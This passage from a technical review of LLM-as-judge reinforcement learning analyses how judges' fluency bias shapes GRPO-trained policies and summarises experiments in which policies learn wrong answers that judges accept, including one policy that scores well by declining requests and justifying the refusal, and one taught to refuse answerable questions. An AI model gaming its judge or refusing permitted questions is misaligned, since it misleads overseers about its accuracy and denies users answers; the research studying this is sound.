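Training no longer improves accuracy once b/β reaches about 0.78. At a b/β of 0.5, accuracy is still above its starting point, but B, the unusual right answer, has already lost a quarter of its probability.

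Comparing one right answer with the wrong one shows why. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by

exp( (quality gap − b × log(p₀ of wrong / p₀ of right)) / β )

so the right answer gains on the wrong one only if its lead in quality exceeds the fluency bonus. At b/β = 1 the two exactly cancel for A, which stays half as likely as the wrong answer. B started out six times less likely than the wrong answer and falls further behind. The penalty strength β affects only the size of the change. A stronger drift penalty therefore limits the damage, but it shrinks the gains from correctness along with it, and it can't make an answer gain ground that would otherwise lose it.

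An exponent above 1 does not necessarily make the trained policy more repetitive overall, because the quality term can spread probability back out. In the example, two independent samples give the same answer with probability 0.46 before training, 0.39 after training without the fluency term, and 0.52 after training with b/β = 1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the starting policy and those human answers.

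### When sharpening raises accuracy

The same bias helps when the most likely answer is right. Swapping two of the probabilities, so that A has 0.6 and the wrong answer has 0.3, makes the starting accuracy 0.70. Training raises it to 0.82 without a fluency term and to 0.89 with b/β = 1.

Tomihari and Sato proved that when a policy is sharpened by raising its probabilities to a growing exponent, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the current distribution. Sharpening therefore improves accuracy where likely answers tend to be right and reduces it where they tend to be wrong. In one experiment, they sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the probabilities of whole answers raised approximately to the fourth power. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 0.508 to 0.714 with no judge and no answer key. Applying the same power to each token separately,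 which amounts to lowering the sampling temperature, gave 0.683. The two methods differ because, with a power over whole answers, the probability of choosing each token also depends on how predictable the rest of the answer will be after it. Accuracy stayed at zero for a randomly initialised network, where likelihood is unrelated to correctness.

This makes a fluency preference hard to spot from average accuracy. Training with a biased judge could raise the policy's average accuracy on a benchmark it mostly solves, while making it worse on the questions where the answer it gives most often is wrong. A correct reward would have improved the policy most on those same questions.

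### What reweighting the advantages can do

Advantage reweighting multiplies each rollout's advantage by a positive factor before the update and leaves the judge's scores unchanged. In the earlier group of five rollouts, the correct answer and the well-written wrong answer each had an advantage of +1.22. A factor of 0.5 reduces the wrong answer's advantage to +0.61, so the update still raises that answer's probability, but half as strongly. An exact checker would have made that advantage negative, which no positive factor can do.

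Slowing the growth of the fluent wrong answer can still help, because the right answer may then hold a larger share of the probability by the time the judge accepts every rollout and learning on that question stops. Since probabilities must add up to 1, a wrong answer with a small positive advantage can also lose probability if the others in its group gain much faster. This happens roughly when its weighted advantage falls below the average weighted advantage. In this group, that would take a factor of more than 4 on the correct answer, so moderate weights are not enough.

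Reweighting also has a side effect. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, but after the factor of 0.5 is applied, these five add up to about −0.6. On balance, the update now lowers the probability of the sampled answers, regardless of their quality, and raises that of answers the policy did not sample. If the rollouts come from exactly the policy in training, this push averages out over many batches and adds only noise. In practice they seldom do. Lambert explains that the software that samples answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities even from the same weights, and that large systems often sample from a slightly outdated copy. The push then has a consistent direction, with a positive average advantage moving the trained policy toward the sampling policy and a negative average moving it away.

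Ordinary GRPO has this drift too. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that advantages can sum to zero over a group but still have a nonzero average at a particular point within an answer. The expected advantage is positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake. Score centering subtracts the average update direction under the sampling policy at each token. This removes the drift whatever the advantages sum to, and changes nothing when the sampling and trained policies match. A cruder fix is to subtract the group's new average from the weighted advantages. That would restore the zero sum, but raise the wrong answer's advantage from +0.61 to +0.73, undoing part of the reweighting. It could also change the sign of an advantage close to zero.

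### Subtracting a fluency term instead

The other option is to correct the reward before computing the advantages. The training code subtracts b̂ × log p₀(y) from each score, where b̂ is an estimate of b, the judge's preference for fluency. The exponent in the closed form then becomes 1 + (b − b̂)/β. A perfect estimate returns the exponent to 1 and the accuracy in the worked example to 0.57. If b/β is 1 and b̂ is half of b, accuracy is 0.46.

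Subtraction can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose the fluent wrong answer in the group of five has a log-probability 2 higher than the other four rollouts, which are all equally likely, and b̂ is 0.5. The correction lowers the wrong answer's reward by 1 relative to the others, making it equal to the reward of the rejected rollouts. The wrong answer's advantage is now −0.50 and the correct answer's is +2.00, the same values as with an exact checker.

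The same power makes a bad estimate dangerous. Suppose a question has one right answer with starting probability 0.6 and forty different wrong answers with 0.01 each, and the quality values are the same as before. A perfect correction gives an accuracy of 0.75. If b/β is 1 and b̂ is twice the true value, the exponent is zero, the starting policy drops out of the formula, and accuracy falls to 2/42, or about 0.05. Language models can produce very many unlikely wrong answers, so overcorrecting may well be worse than not correcting at all. Overcorrecting is also easy, because fluent answers are more often right. If b̂ is estimated from answers of unequal quality, it will include some of the judge's legitimate preference for correct answers.

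Capping the correction can limit the risk. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for high-perplexity answers to the rewards from an exact checker. This is the same as subtracting a fluency term, except that they measured fluency by the current policy's average log-probability. They wanted more exploration, but feared that an unlimited bonus would teach the policy to write surprising but poor answers. They therefore capped the bonus at a fraction of the original reward's size, so it can't make a negative reward positive. With a biased judge, the same cap would prevent the correction from moving an accepted wrong answer below the rejected ones. The wrong answer would get a negative advantage only in groups where the judge accepts most of the answers, because there the bonus determines which accepted answers fall below the average.

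Another option is to fit the correction to data with known answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combined the likelihoods of four small models to choose among sampled answers to school mathematics problems. It fitted a weight for each model, which could be negative, on 200 problems with gold rewards. The weight on Phi-3.5-mini's likelihood was 35.0 when Qwen2-1.5B wrote the answers and 8.8 when Phi-3.5-mini wrote them. The paper did not train a policy, but a training run would presumably also need to re-estimate b as the policy changes.

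### What the model assumes

The derivation uses the summed log-probability of a whole answer, while perplexity depends on the average per token. Two equally good 500-token solutions with perplexities of 1.5 and 2 differ by 0.29 in average log-probability and by 144 in summed log-probability. With b/β = 1, a bonus on the average multiplies the odds in favour of the more predictable solution by 1.33, while a bonus on the sum multiplies them by e^144. No plausible judge has a preference that strong, so b would have to be tiny for summed log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues fitted their values of 0.57 and 0.65 to per-token likelihoods, so those values can't be used directly in the exponent. With an average, the exponent becomes 1 + b/(β × length), so it differs between long and short answers.

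The model also assumes that the judge and the starting policy assign the same likelihoods to text. If they don't, the judge's likelihood replaces p₀ in the fluency term, and training pulls the policy toward text the judge rates as likely instead of sharpening the policy's own distribution. This could even improve accuracy. In the worked example, if the judge assigns likelihoods of 0.2 to the wrong answer, 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, accuracy at b/β = 1 is 0.77.

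When a policy serves as its own judge, the fluency term uses the current policy's probability, which changes during training, instead of p₀. This reduces the effective drift penalty from β to β − b. Once b reaches β, the best policy puts all its probability on a single answer.

A judge's preference may not rise linearly with fluency. It may level off once a text is fluent enough, or favour one model's style over another that is just as predictable, as the reward models studied by Fein and colleagues did. GRPO also does not maximise exactly this objective, because its division by each group's standard deviation in effect sets a different β for every question. In recipes without a drift penalty, the formula's optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, and how close a real policy gets to that depends on when training stops.

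## Training experiments: what models learn from judges that accept plausible answers

A training experiment can show whether a policy learns from a judge's errors, which can't be learned by scoring fixed texts. Researchers usually choose problems with known answers and keep the answer key out of training. The policy learns only from the judge's scores, and the researchers check its answers against the key as training proceeds. If the scores rise but accuracy does not, the policy has learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepts. Few of the experiments include the further measurements needed to find out which property of those answers the judge responds to.

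### A model that trains on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models by self-play, with the same model writing and judging the answers. The model answered each question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, four times. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing a solution, and accepted those that scored at least 0.5. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't use group advantages as GRPO does, but the judge's scores still determine which answers training favours.

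Zhou deliberately weakened the policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, by requiring a fixed answer format and switching off its reasoning mode. It got only about 20% of the problems right, though the same model can solve 93% of them under better conditions. The low accuracy gives the judge many wrong answers to accept or reject.

The model judged its own answers. On the 1,319 test problems, training raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

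Since the judge changes along with the policy, a rising pass rate could mean that the judge has become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the starting model and had it judge wrong answers from before and after training. Its false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, and from 0.44 to 0.93 in the same test of an 8B model. Because the judge was frozen, the increase came from changes in the answers, so the main effect is the same as when a fixed judge scores a separate policy.

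In a control run, the preference pairs came from the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts, with everything else unchanged. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. In the matching run with the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy did not improve. DPO alone therefore does not produce the inflated pass rate.

### How large the gap can get

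A short calculation shows how the gap depends on accuracy. Let a be the policy's accuracy. The judge accepts all correct answers except those it rejects by mistake, plus the wrong answers it accepts by mistake:

pass rate = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

Subtracting a from both sides gives

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

FPR is at most 1, and the last term can only lower the result, so the gap is at most 1 − a. Before training, the 4B model had an accuracy of 0.209, an FPR of 0.651 and an FNR of about 0.036. The formula gives 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507, which matches the measured gap. After training, the gap was 0.735, close to its upper limit of 0.798.

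In this form the bound could not fail, although Zhou calls it falsifiable, because it only restates that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. It is still useful for measuring how much room a policy has to exploit its judge. When the 4B model could reason step by step, its starting accuracy was 0.836, so the ceiling was 0.164, and the gap after training was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered correctly 89% of the time, the gap was slightly negative.

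The headline figures therefore come from a policy that is wrong most of the time, and suppressing its reasoning is an artificial way to make it so. Hard problems can have a similar effect. When a 1.7B model wrote programs with its reasoning switched on, 30% of them passed their tests, and the model's own verdicts were already too generous by 0.275 before any training.

Exploitation also does not occur in every run, which is hidden by the averages. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed, again with accuracy around 0.24. In three runs the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no gain in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise.

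### Other judges and a panel

A policy that trains on its own verdicts might learn to give wrong answers that only it would accept. Zhou therefore tested the answers on judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run where the panel was most robust.

| Judge | FPR before training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own starting model) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
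| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 0.44 | 0.55 |

All the judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers after training, though Llama's share rose only slightly. The panel did little better than Llama alone. It accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, compared with the 47% expected if the three judges made their mistakes independently (the product of their individual rates). Requiring the judges to agree unanimously helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and these judges' mistakes partly overlapped.

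Zhou also tried the panel as the training reward. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou instructed the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject an answer if unsure, but this did not help much, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. In the commit-first version, the judge can see the policy's answer throughout, but it must write down its own answer before comparing the two, and the policy's answer passes only if they match. On a sample of 128 problems, the false positive rate fell to 1.2%. The judge's own answer was right 97% of the time.

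Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which seeing an answer biases the judge toward accepting it. A judge that first solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its FPR therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07 on these problems. An FPR ten times as high means that the judge was not checking the answer against an independent solution, regardless of its instructions.

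The two versions differ in more than the order of the steps, however. The ordinary judge gives a graded score and then an explanation, while the commit-first judge produces its own final answer and checks whether the answer being graded matches it. Some of the improvement may come from replacing a graded score with this comparison. The commit-first method also requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to match exactly, so it doesn't suit essays or proofs.

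Having a judge commit to its own solution first can backfire when the judge is too weak. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each programming problem and compared how often they accepted their pick with how often it passed the tests. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap between these rates from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

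A judge that solves the problem before seeing the policy's answer can also supply the training reward. In three such runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, however, so this reward prevented exploitation but didn't teach the policy to solve more problems.

### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO without a drift penalty and kept every judge frozen and separate from the policy. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which had first been trained on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions and could write out their reasoning. The eight judges ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and Wang trained 12 policy-judge combinations for 150 to 250 steps. Each judge received the problem and the solution and answered Yes or No, and the reward was its calibrated probability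 of Yes.

Accuracy on 200 held-out problems, averaged over each pair's runs, never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value in any of the 12 pairs. The judges' acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, whose accuracy before training was 0.33.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
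|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

AUC measures how well a judge separates right from wrong. It is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fooled fraction is

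(FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

averaged over steps 101 to 150. It is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start and 1 if it accepts them all.

The worst result in the table also shows that the bound on the gap fails if it uses the accuracy before training, as one version of Zhou's bound does. The policy began with an accuracy of 0.33, which would cap the gap at 0.67. After the policy was trained against OLMo-2-1B, the judge accepted nearly all its answers but only 2% were right, a gap of about 0.98. Accuracy stayed roughly the same in self-play, but it can also fall sharply while the reward rises.

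Accuracy can stay flat because of the judge or because the training recipe is too weak to teach anything. To separate these causes, Wang repeated the training with a gold reward and tested the resulting policies on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy gained 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' scores explain why it didn't improve in the earlier runs. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, but the interval (−0.015 to 0.059) includes zero, so a weak recipe may explain why it didn't improve under the judges. The recipe can't explain why this policy collapsed under the weakest judges, because its accuracy was still 0.32 after 150 steps of training with the gold reward.

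Accuracy on the training samples was misleading in these runs. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.23 in 50 steps when Wang sampled its answers at random, but by only 0.035 when it always took the most likely next token, a change within the margin of error. Training had mostly concentrated the random samples on answers the policy already preferred, the sharpening that the theory predicts from a fluency bonus. But gold reward produced the same early rise, so sharpening does not prove that there was a fluency bonus.

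Judges with a higher AUC were harder to fool. Over the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less often. Size predicted the fooled fraction poorly across families, since the fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Wang tested whether the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the policy. In one planned comparison, the 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7B judge had over the larger policy, yet the 3B judge was half fooled 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own quality matters more. Wang acknowledges that the twelve pairs, which share judges and policies, are too few to settle the question statistically.

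### What gets past the judge

The wrong answers that the judges accepted look like ordinary homework mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but finished with "5 (Randy) + 8 (Peter) + 28 (Quincy) = 31 pictures", when the sum is 41. The 7B judge, the best of the eight, scored this solution 0.82.

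Wang sorted 220 such answers by their first error. Of these, 127 had a wrong plan, such as one with a missing step, 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the strong judge as under the weak ones. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones (124 and 146 tokens on average under Qwen2.5-3B) in all but one pair, where the lengths were about equal, so the policies were not getting wrong answers accepted by writing more.

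Wang also tested whether these answers fool other judges, and found less transfer than Zhou's table might suggest. Wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. The fractions were between 0.07 and 0.36 for answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges. On the same scale, Zhou's results are 0.17 for Llama, 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.65 for Gemma. The two studies therefore agree about Llama, and the amount of transfer depends heavily on the judge.

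### Larger models and judges that reason

Training on a judge never helped these small models much, but it has helped more in other experiments. Agnihotri and Kapoor's 1.7B policy improved almost as much with a much larger judge as with the answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics with a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 0.726, then fell while the reward kept rising. Training with exact rewards raised it to 0.773. The policy had started slightly below 0.667, so training with the weak judge produced more than half the gain of training with exact rewards before the policy began to exploit the judge.

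Stopping training at peak accuracy would avoid the damage, but finding that peak requires the answer key, which would make the judge unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy to criticise solutions and showed the critiques to the judge. Accuracy peaked higher, at 0.747, and held up for longer. In early trials, the critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured wordy text, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words.

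A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this on general requests, which have no answer key. The researchers treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct, and used about 164,000 examples it had scored to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some judges gave a score from 0 to 9 directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the large model's. The researchers then trained three policies on the judges' scores.

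Policies learned to exploit non-reasoning judges of every size tested. Their scores from the training judge climbed toward 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With a larger training judge, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later. A drift penalty did not prevent the fall. When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with those from the training judge.

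The policy that the researchers examined most closely had learned to score well by declining requests and surrounding the refusal with text that presented it as correct. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, gave these responses high ratings. On Arena-Hard, the policy, which was built on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A stronger judge is therefore a poor substitute for a gold reward, because it can share the training judge's weaknesses and lead researchers to mistake exploitation for quality.

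The study also shows that testing a judge on fixed texts reveals little about how it will work in training. Two of the reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, scoring 85.9 and 86.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The first had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and the second had learned only from its scores. When policies were trained with the first judge, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. With the second, those scores rose and then fell, as they had with judges that did not reason.

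### What carries over to new questions

A judge's mistakes matter most if the policy generalises them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 GRPO experiments in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for an abstention, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge accepted the answer more than half the time.

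Rewarding a wrong answer mostly affected the policy's answers to that same question. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Training with a lenient judge still did harm because the policy never learned to abstain. Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with a lenient judge and 11 after training with the answer key.

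A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In one test, Yue and Vance used questions about the best-known subjects in PopQA, a set of factual questions. At its normal threshold, Llama's judge (Qwen3.5-9B) accepted 49% of wrong answers and rejected 13% of correct ones, a BI of +0.36. When they raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of all answers, it accepted 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 56% of the correct ones, a BI of −0.54. Measured against the correct answers, on a scale where 100 means every answer is right and an abstention scores 50, the policy scored 80.7 before training, 81.7 after training with the lenient judge, and 69.0 after training with the strict one.

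The refusals were also concentrated on particular kinds of question. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states on the test list, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Afterwards it refused to name 98% of them, but still answered nearly all questions about present-day states. The training set contained only twelve questions about former states that Llama answered correctly, and the strict judge had rejected eleven of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being right, and the threshold was 98%.

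To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand. The grader was otherwise no stricter than the answer key. Llama refused to name 5% of the unseen former-state capitals if the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% if it rejected them all. Training had not erased the information, because the model named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges rejected the same answers. The two policies trained on that vote stopped naming 85% and 95% of the capitals they had previously named correctly.

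The result most relevant to fluency is that when a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Length is part of an answer's form, which doesn't depend on the question, so a policy can apply it anywhere. A policy rewarded for fluent wording should carry it over to new questions in the same way, though Yue and Vance did not test this. Form may also explain why the mathematics experiments look so different. In Wang's runs, acceptance rose on held-out problems, so the policies must have learned something general, and a worked solution has much more form to learn than a two-word answer.

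### Evidence on fluency itself

These experiments show that policies learn to produce wrong answers that a judge accepts as right. Fluency could make these answers plausible, but so could a sensible-looking plan, a confident tone, a familiar format or an error in a part of the answer that the judge does not check. To separate fluency from the other causes, researchers would have to measure the answers' perplexity under the judge, which neither Zhou nor Wang did.

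The details they do report don't show a consistent pattern. Zhou's Qwen policy learned to write shorter, cleanly structured wrong answers, while the Gemma policy's outputs grew longer in the runs where exploitation occurred. Wang's policies were already writing short, fluent, wrong solutions before training, and the judges accepted some of them, so fluent mistakes after training don't by themselves show that fluency increased. The smallest judge also accepted 97% of the wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit, even though these were not well-formed text.

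One observation suggests a preference for familiar text. When Llama-3.2-3B was the judge, Wang's policies gradually replaced the answer format they had learned with "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's own output. In one run, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format and 81% of those in the old one. However, Wang made this comparison after seeing the data, and policies also changed their format under several other judges.

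Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a policy first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the policy produces the flaw and how often the judge accepts it. Language models make fluent mistakes very often, so a policy could learn to exploit these first even if the judge's preference for them were not especially strong.

Reinforcement learning moves policies toward likely text even when the reward is correct, so a fall in the policy's perplexity would not prove a judge's influence either. Wang measured how probable the policies' sampled answers were under the policies themselves. The average negative log-probability per token fell in four pairs trained with judges, and it also fell with gold reward. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that training on exact rewards makes a policy increasingly write text with low perplexity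 under its starting model. To show a judge's influence, an experiment would have to find a larger fall than gold reward produces, or a fall in perplexity under the judge in particular.

Only one experiment measured fluency, and it had a different purpose. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a chat model in Norwegian, for which few good judges exist. They started from a model already trained on a great deal of Norwegian text and trained it further with eight different judges, some of which wrote Norwegian badly. A separate model scored fluency from 0 to 100. When native speakers had agreed which of two texts was better, this model chose the same text 85.5% of the time.

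The judges' own fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, but all eight policies scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's was 0.067, which is weak evidence by itself because there were only eight pairs and the policies varied so little. The policies' uniformly high scores are more informative. Native speakers confirmed the policy's fluency for one judge, Mistral Nemo, whose policy won 91.8% of the comparisons with the judge's own writing. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the policies stayed fluent because they trained only on their own samples, which were fluent to begin with.

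A judge that writes poor Norwegian could still prefer fluent answers. These judges had an English reference answer to compare with, and their instructions asked about overall quality without mentioning fluency. In a longer run with Mistral Large as the judge, the policy's fluency levelled off at about 93 after 50 steps. Judge-based training therefore need not make a policy steadily more fluent, although this policy started so close to the top of the scale that its score had little room to rise.

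## Perplexity-aware GRPO: how the reweighting works

Perplexity-aware GRPO (Tian et al., AAAI 2026) trains a judge on solutions whose true labels are known. The name refers to the perplexity of the solution being judged, not of the critique the judge writes.

The method gives more weight to verdicts that accept a surprising solution or reject a predictable one. These verdicts, which Tian and colleagues call counter-preference, go against the judge's usual tendency, and ordinary GRPO has few of them to reinforce.

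### Solutions with known labels

The problems come from the MATH training set, and the solutions come from the same three small models that wrote the OPS solutions. Each model contributed 1,920 solutions to the final set of 5,760, and half of each model's solutions are correct. A judge therefore gains nothing by learning to recognise Mistral's style and reject it. It could still gain by relying on perplexity if each model's correct solutions tend to be more predictable than its wrong ones.

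Equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions also discourage a cruder shortcut, giving every solution the same verdict. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a judge trained on unbalanced data drifted toward calling every solution false, and a 1:1 mix fixed the problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. When they sampled the solutions at random, most were wrong, and the model's verdicts were right 74.9% of the time on a balanced test. Larger rewards for the rarer label raised this to 77.4%, and taking one correct and one wrong solution per question raised it to 78.6%.

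The answer key shows whether a solution's final answer is correct, but not where a wrong solution makes its first error. To locate that error, Tian and colleagues used one large model to split each solution into steps and another, a process reward model, to score every step. They labelled the first step that scored below 0.8 as the error. As with OPS, they dropped solutions whose step scores disagreed with the answer key. The error locations therefore come from a learned judge, and such judges have biases too. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on a process reward model's scores that lost 43% of its reward gain when its answers were rephrased. If the scorer here gave low scores to unusual wording, the filter may have removed some of the surprising but correct solutions that are most useful to the method.

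### A graded reward

For each solution, the model comments on the steps, gives a verdict and, if it rejects the solution, quotes the first wrong step. It earns 0.1 for following the required format. Accepting a correct solution earns another 0.8. Rejecting a wrong one earns 0.6 plus an overlap score between 0 and 1, which compares the quoted step with the labelled one. (The overlap score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rounded to one decimal place.)

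| Solution | Critique | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | 0.9 |
| Correct | Rejects it | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Accepts it | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Rejects it but quotes an unrelated step | 0.7 |
| Wrong | Rejects it and quotes the labelled step exactly | 1.7 |

According to Tian and colleagues, a plain reward of 0 or 1 would teach the model to accept too many solutions, since a 1 is easier to earn on correct solutions. This makes sense if a critique has to find the error in a wrong solution to earn a 1. On many wrong solutions, all the critiques would then score 0, and only the correct solutions would provide a learning signal.

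GRPO cancels much of the effect of the exact reward values. It compares critiques of the same solution, so a group never mixes correct and wrong solutions, and it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward. For a correct solution, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. For a wrong solution, the advantages depend on how the reward is split between the verdict and locating the error. Yang and colleagues did shift their model's behaviour by changing reward levels. With a reward of 0.8 for a right rejection and 0.6 for a right acceptance, the model accepted fewer solutions, and fewer of those acceptances were mistaken. Swapping the values had the opposite effect. The levels may not have cancelled because they pooled critiques and answers in one group.

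### Two splits and two weights

The training code samples five critiques of each solution and computes their advantages as in ordinary GRPO. It then splits the whole batch by true label, and splits each of those classes again by the critique's verdict. This gives four subgroups: correct solutions accepted, correct solutions rejected, wrong solutions accepted and wrong solutions rejected. For each subgroup it computes the mean perplexity of the solutions, and from that a weight for every critique:

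critique accepts: weight = solution's perplexity / subgroup mean

critique rejects: weight = subgroup mean / solution's perplexity

A critique therefore gets a weight above 1 if it accepts an unusually surprising solution or rejects an unusually predictable one. The code multiplies each critique's advantage by its weight.

The averages run over critiques, so a solution that all five critiques accept counts five times toward the mean for accepted solutions. Acceptance weights average exactly 1 within a subgroup. Rejection weights average slightly more, because the solution's perplexity is in the denominator. For rejected solutions with perplexities of 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.75, which average 1.08. The weights have no upper limit. In a subgroup with a mean perplexity of 2, a critique that accepts a garbled solution with a perplexity of 20 would get a weight of 10. GRPO's clipping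 would not prevent this, because it limits the change in a token's probability, not the advantage.

Tian and colleagues do not say whether the code recomputes perplexity as the judge learns. If it keeps the starting model's values, the weights continue to oppose the judge's initial preference even after training has removed it.

### Two correct solutions

Suppose a correct solution has a perplexity of 4 under the judge. In this batch, the mean perplexity is 2 for correct solutions that the judge accepted and 3 for those it rejected. Two of the five critiques accept the solution and three reject it, so the accepting critiques have an advantage of +1.22 and the rejecting ones −0.82. The acceptance weight is 4/2 = 2 and the rejection weight is 3/4 = 0.75, which changes the advantages to +2.45 and −0.61. The update therefore reinforces the correct verdict on this high-perplexity solution twice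 as strongly as it would without the weights.

For a correct solution with a perplexity of 1.5 and the same split of verdicts, the acceptance weight is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the rejection weight is 3/1.5 = 2, so the advantages become +0.92 and −1.63. The counter-preference verdict, rejection, again gets the heavier weight, but here it is a mistake, so the weight doubles the penalty. In practice, a judge would probably accept such a predictable solution more often. If four of the five critiques accept it, the lone rejection has an advantage of −2 before weighting and −4 after.

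The same thing happens with wrong solutions. This table uses the same subgroup means for both classes.

| Solution | Weight on the right verdict | Weight on the mistaken verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, perplexity 4 | 2 (accept) | 0.75 (reject) |
| Correct, perplexity 1.5 | 0.75 (accept) | 2 (reject) |
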